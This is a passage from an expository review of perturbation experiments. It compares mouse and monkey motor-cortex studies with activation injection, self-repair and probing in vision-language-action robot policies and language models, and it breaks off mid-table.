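The random-direction control does not test whether the policy as a whole is in a natural state. During injection, the last two layers hold the donor's activations while the rest of the policy processes the recipient's images and instruction. Each part may be in a state it often reaches, but the two states may never occur together.

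This is coordinate patching on a larger scale. Suppose the vision-language model encodes the scene as one number and the expert encodes the planned movement as another, with the same correlation of 0.9 as before. If the scene is at −1 and the experimenter sets the plan to 1, each number is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the pair is at a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5. Bryce Grant and colleagues measured the distance at each of the two layers separately, so they could not have detected such a mismatch.

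Mismatches involving the random numbers that start each action chunk can cause errors in the resulting actions. In the simulated experiments, the donor's corrections and the recipient's random numbers were both natural but didn't belong together, so the resulting actions did not match the donor's. On the physical arm, the same mismatch also made the gripper command too large, until the experimenters matched the random numbers.

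The severity of the mismatch depends on the experiment. All LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so if the arm follows the donor's path, the cameras see roughly what they saw in the donor episode, and the injected activations conflict mainly with the instruction. The conflict is much greater in the displaced-object trials, because the injected activations close the gripper at the old position while the images show the object elsewhere. π0.5 probably never combines those images with that command under normal control, so its failure to correct the grasp is a response to a situation the experimenters created.

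The depth of the injection matters too. At layers 16 and 17, a conflict with the rest of the policy can hardly affect the current action. After an injection at an earlier layer, the later layers could settle the conflict in the way they normally choose between objects, or they could do something that they never do in an ordinary episode. Unfortunately, **the earlier injections that would tell us most about selection are also the ones most likely to create unnatural combinations.**

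The simplest remedy is same-scene injection, where only the instructions differ, because π0.5 can then reach the injected state in that scene. Bryce Grant and colleagues report that this method could steer every model with separate pathways towards the injected target. The recipient's instruction still conflicts with the injected activations, but studying a choice between two objects requires some conflict, and this is about the smallest available.

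### Flagging and avoiding unnatural states

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) automates the check for unnatural states in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The software fits a covariance matrix to ordinary activations and flags any patched state at a large Mahalanobis distance from them. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch changes the score only slightly, and pernicious if it changes the score a lot.

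The distance check would be easy to add to experiments on robot policies, but the labels "harmless" and "pernicious" are less reliable. A patch with a small effect in the tested context can still cause a dormant change that appears in another context, and a patch with a large effect may have worked through the usual pathway. The label also depends on the outcome measured. The random vectors in π0.5 would look harmless if the experimenter measured only how often the arm followed the donor, but pernicious if the experimenter measured how often it completed its own task.

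Satchel Grant and colleagues propose to prevent large departures in the first place. Their method applies when an experimenter trains an algorithm to find the subspace that holds a particular variable, such as the chosen object. Such algorithms usually aim only for the correct behaviour after the patch. The proposed training loss adds a penalty for unnatural states:

$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + \varepsilon \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h^{*} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^{*}) \right)$$

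Here *ĥ* is the patched state, *h*\* is the average of natural states in which the variables already have the intended values, and ε is the weight of the penalty. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a small artificial task, a version that penalised only departures along the relevant dimensions reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states (the least average movement that turns one cloud of points into the other) from 0.032 to 0.007. Subspaces found this way also worked better on classes the algorithm had not seen.

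Satchel Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't eliminate them. One reason is that an average of natural states may not be natural. In their example, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three hidden units are at 0 in that state, so the network doesn't answer A. Similarly, if a robot can reach around either side of an obstacle, the average of the two reaches may go straight into the obstacle.

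Some of the 2026 methods for steering robot policies also limit how far an edit moves the state. According to Bryce Grant and colleagues, Miao and colleagues raised the success rates of three VLAs by pushing one layer towards a subspace that they had found in successful episodes. Buurmeijer and colleagues make the smallest edit that gives a linear readout the desired value. But the smallest edit on a ruler may not be the most natural one. To raise a readout *w·h* by an amount *g* with the least Mahalanobis distance from the current state, the edit should be

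$$\delta = \frac{g}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\,\Sigma\, w$$

Suppose the readout is the sum of two independent units with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the experimenter wants to raise it by 10.1. The smallest edit by Euclidean distance adds 5.05 to each unit, which is about five standard deviations for the second. The formula instead adds 10 to the first and 0.1 to the second, so neither unit moves by more than one standard deviation.

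When units vary together, an edit that keeps the state natural also changes whatever usually accompanies the readout. If π0.5 normally turns its wrist differently for a cup than for a bowl, a natural edit from "bowl" to "cup" will probably change the wrist's motion too. An experimenter who wants to change only the choice of object may then have to accept a somewhat unnatural state, and use several kinds of edit to check that the result doesn't depend on that unnaturalness.

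## Watching how the system recovers

An experimenter who overwrites part of a controller chooses that part's state and cuts it off from its ordinary inputs, so the immediate effect can't reveal what normally sets the state. When the overwriting stops, those inputs determine the state again, so what happens next can reveal this.

The aftermath also matters when a disturbance seems to have no effect. Suppose an experimenter briefly silences a brain area while a monkey waits to reach, and the monkey then reaches normally. The area may have no role in reaching, or the silencing may have erased a plan that the rest of the brain restored before the go signal. To tell which, the experimenter has to record neural activity between the disturbance and the movement.

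### A plan that comes back

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) made such recordings in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor area that mice use to plan licks. Their mice learned from a touch whether to lick left or right, but had to wait before licking. During the wait, ALM activity predicts which way the mouse will lick.

Planning activity recovered after the experimenters silenced ALM in one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. It returned quickly along the dimensions that predict the coming lick, while other differences from normal activity remained. When the experimenters cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, each hemisphere could still maintain a plan. So a hemisphere needs the other one only to recover a plan it has lost.

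Brief silencing of one side can therefore have little effect on behaviour even if that side normally helps hold the plan. In a later version of the experiment, mice chose correctly on 83.9% of ordinary trials and on 77.3% of trials with brief silencing of one hemisphere. Taken alone, this drop of 6.6 percentage points could make the silenced side seem to matter little.

That later experiment (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*) also showed large differences between mice that are lost in the average. The team recorded from both hemispheres at once while silencing one with light. In many mice, each hemisphere kept its choice-related activity while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also abolished this activity in the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. In those mice, the activity did not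 recover after the left side was silenced.

The difference seems to depend partly on where the sensory information arrives. These mice felt the object with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left.

On undisturbed trials, the researchers could usually predict the upcoming lick from activity in either hemisphere. But a second copy of the information isn't necessarily a backup, since it may disappear along with the original. Similarly, researchers who decode the same goal from several layers of a neural policy don't know whether any copy can survive without the rest unless they disturb one layer and record the others.

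### Returning, staying or switching

After experimenters briefly silenced ALM on both sides, the mice licked left or right more or less at random. ALM had lost the instruction, but its activity still settled into the pattern for one of the two licks, and that activity predicted which way the mouse would lick on each trial.

This suggests that ALM activity has two stable end points. Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares this kind of activity to a ball. In a continuous attractor, activity can stay at whatever level it started at, like a ball on flat ground. With two discrete attractors, activity settles at one of two levels, like a ball that rolls into one of two valleys. ALM may also store nothing itself, with a steady input from elsewhere holding its activity in place.

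In an invented example, *x* stands for activity along the dimension that predicts the lick, with 1 for right and −1 for left. The three possibilities are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \qquad \text{(flat ground)}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,(x_t - x_t^3) \qquad \text{(two valleys)}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,(1 - x_t) \qquad \text{(steady outside input)}$$

Each system starts at 1, and an experimenter pushes it to either 0.2 or −0.2.

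| System | After a push to 0.2 | After a push to −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | Stays at 0.2 | Stays at −0.2 |
| Two valleys | Returns to 1 | Moves on to −1 |
| Steady outside input | Returns to 1 | Returns to 1 |

All three systems are in the same state when the push ends, so the experimenter can tell them apart only by what they do afterward. The weaker push still doesn't show whether a system has two valleys or a steady outside input. To find out, the experimenter has to push the state past the ridge between the valleys, which is at 0 here.

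Inagaki and colleagues (2019) did this in mice by briefly shifting ALM activity with light during the wait. The activity usually returned to the end point for the correct lick, but occasionally it moved to the other end point and the mouse licked the wrong way. According to the Simons Foundation article, recordings from inside single neurons showed no sign that the cells themselves were slow to change, so the memory probably depends on the connections between neurons.

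These switches are better evidence about selection than most of the results so far. In the mice, a brief push led to the other action after the push had ended, as one would expect if it had disturbed the part that holds the choice. In the toy policy, by contrast, an arm turned back when the experimenter stopped overwriting the relay.

Areas beyond ALM may also help hold the choice. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, interpret the results as discrete attractors driven by external input, and cite evidence that the cerebellum helps shape ALM's attractors. The attractors may therefore belong to a loop through several areas, and perturbing that loop at any point might switch the choice.

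With two stable states, a null effect is also harder to interpret, because a push that fails to change the choice may have been too weak to cross the ridge between them. Averages are misleading too. If activity returns to 1 on nine trials out of ten and switches to −1 on the tenth, the mean is 0.8, which looks like a slightly incomplete recovery on every trial.

### Correcting only the errors that matter

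Li, Daie and colleagues found that activity recovered along some dimensions but not others. Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021) offer an explanation in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*. They simulated 200 motor cortex neurons that drive a two-jointed arm. The network's state just before a reach largely determines how the reach unfolds, so preparing a reach means bringing the network to a suitable starting state.

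Many starting states are suitable, because only about 8 of the 200 dimensions strongly affect the movement. Some deviations along the other dimensions fade before they affect the arm. Others change the neurons' activity throughout the reach, but their effects on the arm cancel out.

Kao and colleagues define the prospective motor error of a state as the total error that would result if the movement started from it immediately. They then work out which input to the cortex would reduce this error fastest without using too much energy. In the simplest case, the input is

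$$u = u^{*} + K\,\delta x$$

The first term is a constant input for the intended reach. The second corrects δ*x*, the current deviation from a suitable starting state, and the matrix *K* determines how strongly the input corrects each part of that deviation. Because corrections use energy, the input with the best *K* does little to correct deviations that wouldn't affect the reach. The simulated arm was ready to move after about 50 milliseconds, when most neurons were still far from their final firing rates.

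The team tested this in a fuller version of the model, where the corrections pass through the thalamus. They simulated silencing by exciting 60% of the inhibitory neurons for 400 milliseconds during preparation. This raised the prospective error back to its starting level, undoing the preparation so far. After the silencing ended, the error fell back to normal and the reaches were accurate.

The neurons had not fully returned to normal, however. When Kao and colleagues shuffled the remaining deviations among the neurons just before the movement, the reaches became inaccurate. The amount of deviation was the same, but some of it now lay along dimensions that mattered. For a rough idea of the size of this effect, suppose the remaining deviation has a length of 10 and none of it lies in the 8 influential dimensions. Pointing it in a random direction would put about

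$$10 \times \sqrt{8/200} = 2$$

units of it there.

Neural activity can remain altered after a disturbance even when the plan has recovered and the reach is normal. An experimenter therefore has to measure recovery along the dimensions of activity that affect the coming action.

The model also complicates the idea of a null dimension. Planning activity doesn't move the arm while the monkey waits, so it lies in a null dimension of the muscles at that moment, but it determines the reach that follows. If stimulation during the wait causes no twitch, that rules out an immediate effect but not an effect on the later reach.

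All of this comes from a network whose designers gave it an efficient controller. The mouse results fit the model well, but they don't show that a real thalamus computes anything like *K*. Kao and colleagues predict the selective recovery in reaching monkeys and say experimenters could soon test it.

### When the target keeps moving

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, monkeys had to either reach for a stationary target or intercept one that circled at 120° per second. On the trials of main interest, the go signal came after a 900-millisecond wait. Shortly before or after the signal, the experimenters stimulated M1 or premotor cortex for 100 milliseconds, too weakly to evoke a movement.

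Stimulation delayed reaches to the stationary target by about 10 to 15 milliseconds, although in one of the two monkeys only stimulation after the signal had a clear effect. It didn't delay reaches to the moving target. When stimulation came just before the signal, these reaches started about 8 milliseconds earlier, though for one monkey that difference could have been due to chance.

In the recordings, neural activity after stimulation stayed closer to its normal course when the target was moving than when it was stationary, and it also changed faster. The monkeys seemed to form a plan soon after a stationary target appeared and then hold it, whereas with a moving target they had to keep updating the plan until the go signal. Zheng and colleagues think the information needed for this updating also corrects the errors that stimulation causes.

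They reproduced the difference in a network based on Kao and colleagues' model. Corrective feedback continued throughout preparation for the moving target, but for the stationary target they replaced it with a constant input after 200 milliseconds. The network then corrected errors better in the moving condition, which is expected because only that condition still had feedback. The simulation shows that the explanation could work but adds little evidence that it is right.

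The absence of a delay could also be the sum of two opposing effects. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may have acted as an extra go signal, since it changed the monkeys' eye movements in the moving condition. If recovery delayed the reach by 12 milliseconds and the extra signal sped it up by 20, the reach would start 8 milliseconds early even though the stimulation had disrupted the plan. The smaller disturbance in the recordings makes it unlikely that this fully explains the missing delay, but the team had to discard the activity during the stimulation because of electrical interference.

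Other areas may have quickly restored motor cortex's activity, so the null effect with the moving target doesn't show that motor cortex contributes little to preparation.

### Repair by later layers

A neural policy can recover in several places, and a null effect means something different in each case. The fastest recovery happens within a single forward pass, when later layers compensate for a change to an earlier one. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

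Most of the early evidence comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that removing the output of one attention layer often made a later one contribute more to the correct answer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. Later components compensated in every model, but only partly, and the amount varied a lot between prompts.

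The amount of repair is easy to express. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, but removing it lowers the final score by only 2. The share that later components have repaired is

$$1 - \frac{2}{5} = 0.6$$

or 60%. An experimenter who looked only at the final score would underestimate the head's usual contribution by more than half.

Some of this repair needs no backup mechanism. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. If the stream holds (3, 4), dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). If an experimenter sets the first number to zero, the stream becomes (0, 4) and rescaling gives (0, 1). The second number now has more influence, although no component has responded to the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling accounts for a substantial part of self-repair.

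Self-repair may help explain some of the null effects in robot policies. When Grant and colleagues removed single sparse-autoencoder features, 92% of feature-task pairs in OpenVLA-OFT showed no effect on success, compared with 54% in π0.5 and 28% in SmolVLA. They attribute this to concepts being spread redundantly over several features. That is plausible, but the features may also have been irrelevant to those tasks, or later layers may have compensated. If later layers compensated, their contributions should change when the feature is removed, whereas another feature that already carried the same information should stay as active as before.

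Self-repair can't explain much about the main π0.5 injections, because the experimenters overwrote the last two layers and left no later ones to repair the damage. An injection at an earlier layer would leave more layers that could repair it. A weak effect there could mean that the layer contributes little to the choice, or that later layers restored the recipient's plan from the image and text tokens.

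### Correction by new observations

π0.5 keeps no memory of earlier action chunks, so when an experimenter stops injecting, the next forward pass is completely ordinary. Inside the network, recovery is immediate.

After an injection ends, its effects persist outside the network, in the positions of the arm and the objects and in any actions the robot has not yet carried out. If the robot always finishes a chunk of actions, an injection that ends just after π0.5 has computed a chunk can control the arm for another 50 steps. For OpenVLA-OFT, the limit is 8 steps. A policy can therefore look slow to recover just because it produces long chunks.

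Grant and colleagues expect injected plans to have less influence on policies that observe the scene more often and don't follow a precomputed plan. They have not tested this, but the monkeys that had to keep updating their plans also recovered faster. The similarity is limited because those monkeys were correcting a plan they held in their heads, whereas π0.5 starts a new one from each set of images.

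This kind of recovery also limits what we can conclude from success rates. If a policy completes its task after a brief injection, the injection may still have completely controlled the arm while it lasted, leaving the policy enough time to recover afterward.

### Policies with a memory

Some networks do carry an internal state from one step to the next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They could read the network's planned moves and box pushes from its internal state several steps ahead. Adding vectors to that state made the network carry out different plans.

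A disturbance to such a network can outlast its cause, as it can in ALM. After a single push, the memory might return to the old plan, keep the new one, or end up with a mixture that leads to neither. A null effect is also harder to interpret than in π0.5, because a push with no immediate effect may still change a move several steps later.

The distinction is starting to matter for robots too. According to Grant and colleagues, a newer policy called AR-VLA generates its actions one after another with a longer memory of past actions, instead of producing each chunk of actions separately. That memory may give the policy a second place to store a choice, besides the arm's position.

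### Recovery while the disturbance continues

Language models can sometimes recover while they are still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question they were answering. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes broke off partway through an off-topic answer and started again on the original question. Smaller models did so less often.

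The researchers also identified 26 sparse-autoencoder features linked to this behaviour. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of new attempts by about a quarter, so these features seem to contribute to the recovery but don't account for most of it.

A language model's output becomes part of its next input, so once it has written the off-topic words, later forward passes can process them alongside the question. The position of a robot's arm might provide similar information. If a weak injection pulls the arm towards the wrong block, the next images show it heading there, and the policy may correct course. If the last layers are fully overwritten, the policy can't correct course, because nothing from those images reaches the motors.

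Because of this kind of resistance, an experimenter shouldn't judge a steering edit only by the final outcome. A model that reaches the right answer after two false starts has responded to the edit quite differently from one that never left the topic.

### Why frozen weights have no homeostasis

None of these routes resembles how HVC recovered in the days after a lesion to Nif. In the model of that recovery, homeostasis made underactive neurons easier to excite. Homeostasis requires a neuron to keep some record of its recent activity and to change its own properties in response.

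A policy with frozen weights does neither. After 10,000 forward passes with one unit silenced, the policy responds to an input exactly as it would have on the first of those passes. The rescaling inside a transformer restores the overall size of the activity within each pass, but its effect doesn't carry over to the next. A recurrent policy's memory can change what the units receive but not how they respond to it, so permanent adaptation would require retraining.

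Repeated experiments are much easier to interpret in a policy with frozen weights than in a brain, because the same edit with the same inputs, memory and random numbers has the same effect on the first trial as on the thousandth. In a brain, the order of the trials matters. When experimenters silenced neurons in monkeys' MT with light, the effect on the monkeys' judgements weakened over tens of minutes, presumably because later areas adjusted how they used MT's signals.

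A policy's failure to recover is also weaker evidence than an animal's. A finch that still can't sing a month after a lesion has had time to adjust to the loss, but a policy that fails for as long as a layer is held at zero has not. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the layer supplied information nothing else could.

### Injecting, releasing and comparing

The six-policy injection study provides very little evidence about recovery. Grant and colleagues released the policy only when the donor's recording ran out, which happened in fewer than 5% of the cross-task episodes, and by then the donor's task was usually complete. Excluding these episodes changed π0.5's override rate on LIBERO-Goal by at most one percentage point.

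An experiment designed to study recovery would release the policy while both objects were still available. It could go as follows.

1. Choose a scene with two objects within reach and two instructions that the policy follows reliably, one for each object. Record a donor episode for one of them.
2. Start a recipient episode with the other instruction. Inject the donor's activations for the first *k* steps, with matched random numbers.
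3. Stop injecting and discard any actions left in the current chunk. Save the positions and velocities of the arm and all the objects at that moment.
4. Let the policy continue undisturbed. Record which object it picks up and how long it takes to return to its own task, if it does.
5. Start an uninjected run from the saved physical state, with the recipient's instruction and the same random numbers. Record the same things.
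6. Repeat with different values of *k*, so that the release comes at different distances from the two objects.

The fifth step is necessary because the arm's position can preserve a choice that the network has forgotten. In another version of the toy policy, the arm starts near the block at 10 cm, and each block's score depends on both the instruction and how close the arm is:

$$v_{10} = 0.7 + 1 - \frac{|x-10|}{20}, \qquad v_{30} = 0.3 + 1 - \frac{|x-30|}{20}$$

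The instruction favours the 10 cm block, but the two blocks' scores are equal when the arm is at 24 cm. If the experimenter releases the arm at 22 cm, it turns back, but if they release it at 26 cm, it carries on to 30 cm. This looks exactly like the ridge between two valleys, but the policy has no memory, so the valleys come from where the arm and blocks are on the table.

Now suppose the selector does have a memory, which adds 1 to the score of whichever block won at the previous step. The uninjected run starts with this memory blank.

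| Policy and injected stage | Released at | Released run goes to | Uninjected run goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, any stage | 22 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| No memory, any stage | 26 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Memory, injected at the selector | 22 cm | 30 cm | 10 cm |
| Memory, injected at the relay | 26 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |

The two runs can differ only if the policy has a memory, and the direction of the difference depends on where the injection entered. Injecting at the selector changes the choice held in memory, so the arm continues to the donor's block from a position where it would otherwise turn back. Injecting at the relay leaves the original choice in memory, so the arm turns back from a position where it would otherwise continue.

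For π0.5, the two runs should match exactly, so comparing them is a check for software errors such as a leftover action or a stored activation. The main result would be how the chosen object depends on the release position, which would show how strongly the scene can influence the choice relative to the instruction.

For a recurrent policy, a blank memory may itself be unnatural when the arm is halfway through a movement. A better comparison would let the policy run normally but send the donor's recorded commands to the motors instead of the policy's own. The arm would reach the same place, and the policy would have seen the same images, but nobody would have edited its internal state.

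To measure the time to return, the experimenter can give the same images to a second copy of the policy that has a blank memory, and note when the two copies' actions become similar and stay that way. A step-by-step comparison with an ordinary episode wouldn't work, because after the release the arm is somewhere it would not normally be. Some runs will never return, and leaving them out would make recovery look faster than it is. Reporting the share of all runs that have returned by each step avoids this.

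Ending a disturbance can also trigger behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, trained, hungry mice sometimes made a normal reach as soon as the silencing stopped, even with no cue and no pellet. A recurrent policy might do something similar. One control is to inject and release activations from a third task. If the arm still goes to the original donor's object, the donor's plan would not explain the reach, and the release itself may have caused it.

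In π0.5, this design can't separate the stages within a forward pass, because no internal state persists after the release. But the partly formed actions carry over from each of the expert's ten corrections to the next, so injecting during only the first few corrections would also test recovery. If the finished chunk still leads to the recipient's object, the later corrections have undone the injection.

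## Locating the choice: separating what is selected from how the movement is made

To locate a choice, researchers often record activity, look for where it predicts which action will follow, and then disturb that part. In both brains and neural policies, the choice does not always depend on the part that predicts it best.

### A strong signal that the decision could do without

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared MT and LIP in two macaques that judged the direction of a moving pattern and answered with a saccade. They used choice probability to measure how well a neuron's firing predicted the animal's answer. Given two trials with the same stimulus but opposite answers, choice probability is the chance of telling from one neuron's firing which trial was which, so 0.5 is guessing. It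 averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

The team then silenced each area with muscimol and confirmed with nearby electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT in six sessions reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced it by 3.7%, which could have been due to chance, and did not bias the monkeys towards either target.

The drug in LIP did affect the monkeys' behavior in another task. When they were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often, and their saccades to that side were less accurate. So the injections worked, but the motion decision did not seem to depend on the neurons whose activity best predicted it.

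A small calculation shows why prediction and importance can come apart. Suppose a decision depends on the sum of 100 neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts. Each neuron's correlation with the sum is only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1$$

yet silencing all 100 removes the decision's entire basis. Another neuron that receives a copy of the sum correlates with it perfectly, and silencing that neuron changes nothing.

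The signal may also reflect the movement rather than the decision. *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex* (Laamerad, Liu and Pack, 2023) found that choice probability in MT can reflect the movement the monkey uses to report its answer. If the monkey always reports rightward motion with a rightward saccade, recording alone can't separate the decision from the movement.

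### The dispute over LIP

Katz and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Hanks and colleagues, who biased the same kind of decision by electrically stimulating LIP. Katz and colleagues point out that stimulation also activates connected areas, so the bias may not have come from LIP itself. They also allow that LIP may contribute to the decision alongside other areas that can make it without LIP.

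In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) tested that second possibility. They first mapped the LIP neurons that keep firing while a monkey plans a saccade, and found them spread over 6 to 10 millimetres. Then, on one side of the brain in four monkeys, they silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Three monkeys received muscimol, and the fourth received a drug that acted on an inhibitory receptor the researchers had added to the neurons. Two monkeys judged motion and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

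In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced side less often than before. The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

The silenced neurons stayed quiet throughout, and two monkeys tested at the end of a session still preferred a treat on the unaffected side. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network had taken over the decision, and that a null result from inactivation can't rule out a causal role.

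Averaging over many trials can hide a bias that fades. If the bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero by trial 500, it averages 18 points over the first 100 trials but only 5 over 1,000. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and across sessions and found none. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the affected side, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and still saw no clear effect. The amount of tissue silenced is a more likely reason for the difference. The motion displays also differed, and Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier one gave monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time.

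LIP probably contributes to these decisions normally, but the brain can soon compensate for losing much of it. Its role is less certain. According to *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, silencing LIP slows visual search without delaying saccades to remembered places, which suggests a role in attention. But a general attention signal should affect a choice whichever part of the body reports it, and *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* found that LIP mostly influenced choices made with the eyes.

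Silencing the superior colliculus, which exchanges signals with LIP, affects a different part of the decision. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that inactivating it biased choices and also slowed decisions, especially when the motion was weak, as if the animal needed more evidence before committing. For the weakest motion, the delay was about five times the delay in a simple saccade. Silencing LIP had produced either a bias without this pattern or no effect. If these results hold, the decision may not happen in a single place.

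### Instructions that a probe can read and the policy can ignore

The usual way to read information out of a neural policy is with a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a layer's activations. In the six-policy injection study, a probe identified the category of prompt given to π0.5 (a correct instruction, an empty one, a negated one and so on) with 99.3% accuracy. Grant and colleagues report accuracy above 99% for every VLA they tested, but their detailed results list this probe only for π0.5.

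They then removed the instruction and counted how often the policies still completed the task. Each cell below shows success with the correct instruction, then with an empty one.

| Model | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% → 12% | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | not given |
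| X-VLA | 94% → 10% | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 87.6% → 28% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97% → 0% | 93% → 70% | not given | 83% → 67% |
| SmolVLA | not given | 89.2% → 0% | not given | not given |

On LIBERO-Goal, where all tasks share one scene, every policy tested nearly always fails without an instruction. On LIBERO-Object, the objects in view often reveal the task, and OpenVLA-OFT performs almost as well without the instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that policies encode the instruction but use it only when the scene doesn't determine the goal.

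That is broadly right for OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and GR00T, but π0.5 loses most of its success on LIBERO-Object, and SmolVLA loses all of it, even though the scene is informative. SmolVLA also failed in all 12 episodes with an empty, one-word or irrelevant prompt. These two policies may need a familiar instruction to run at all, which would make the instruction's role in them partly permissive.

A wrong instruction is a better test than a missing one because it supplies a competing goal. On LIBERO-Object, when the prompt named another object, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60 to 90% of episodes and GR00T in 50%. On LIBERO-Goal, the rates were 4 to 10% for X-VLA and 0% for GR00T. π0.5 did a task in 96.7% of 30 episodes when the prompt said not to.

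The 99.3% is also limited evidence, because a probe can tell an empty prompt from a full sentence without detecting which object the sentence names. When Grant and colleagues used probes to identify the goal itself in π0.5, accuracy peaked at 76.4% in the vision-language model. Even a perfect goal probe would show only that the information was present, not that the policy used it.

How much a policy relies on its cameras also depends on the benchmark used to test it. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced either the images or the robot's joint readings with zeros and measured how much X-VLA's actions changed. Images accounted for 29.6% of the combined effect on LIBERO and about 93% on a benchmark that simulates a Google robot. All-zero inputs are unnatural, so the exact shares are doubtful, but the difference is large enough that it is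 risky to call a policy "vision-dominated" based on one benchmark.

### A small change that matters a great deal

There is also the opposite mismatch, in which an input strongly affects the action but hardly seems to alter the internal state. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a successor to the GR00T model in the injection study. It altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's long tasks in five ways, from swapping in a synonym to deleting the text.

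They measured the causal effect of each change by patching activations between the normal and altered runs. To save compute, they first estimated the effect at every layer from gradients, using attribution patching, and then checked selected layers with actual patching. Separately, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how far each layer's representation had changed. CKA compares how similar the inputs are to one another in two sets of activations, and a value of 1 means that this pattern of similarities is unchanged.

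In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction word, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest causal effects, mostly in the early layers. But it barely changed the representation as measured by CKA, so ranking the alterations by change in CKA would have put it near the bottom. Deleting the instruction changed CKA the most.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that direction words lie close together in the model's representation, so a small shift is enough to change the action. Suppose the state is (100, 1) for "left" and (100, −1) for "right", and the arm's direction depends only on the sign of the second number. The two states are almost identical by most measures, but they send the arm in opposite directions. CKA also can't detect a shift that all the samples share, because it subtracts the average of each set before comparing them.

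The dissociation was not clear in π0.5, and the estimates for that model are less reliable because attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.09 with real patching, compared with 0.95 in GR00T. The experiment also measured how much each patch changed the error relative to the original demonstration, without having a robot act on the altered instructions. It therefore shows that the words influence the action, but not that the policy would correctly go right instead of left.

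### Misdirected or stalled

Grant and colleagues go beyond decoding in their six-policy injection study and propose that the vision-language model selects the goal while the action expert generates the movement. Their clearest contrast comes from SmolVLA, where the override rate was 78.6% for the expert and 25.6% for the vision-language model. Injection into the expert typically made the arm reach for the wrong place, whereas injection into the vision-language model typically made it stall until the episode timed out.

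This contrast supports the proposal less than it first appears to. If the vision-language model selects the goal, giving it the donor's activations should make the arm set off towards the donor's goal. If the injection had broken something, we would expect the arm to stall instead. In SmolVLA, the experimenters could replace only part of what each layer passes on, so the expert probably received a mixture of two scenes. The high rate for the expert is also unsurprising, because it is the module closest to the motors.

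Probes also give mixed evidence. In SmolVLA, they decoded the physical state of the robot and objects much better from the expert's activations than from the vision-language model's, with scores of 0.58 and 0.13 relative to the best achievable. In π0.5, they decoded the goal somewhat better from the vision-language model's activations, but accuracy was already 64% at the expert's first layer, so both modules carry information about the goal.

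The goal edit is better evidence. In the filler test from π0.5, an edit supplies the missing goal. This test was repeated on the other four VLAs, and the table shows how often each policy completed the chosen task.

| Model | Filler only | Filler plus goal edit | Filler plus another task's edit | True instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 2 of 150 | 139 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 1 of 150 | 46 of 50 |
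| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

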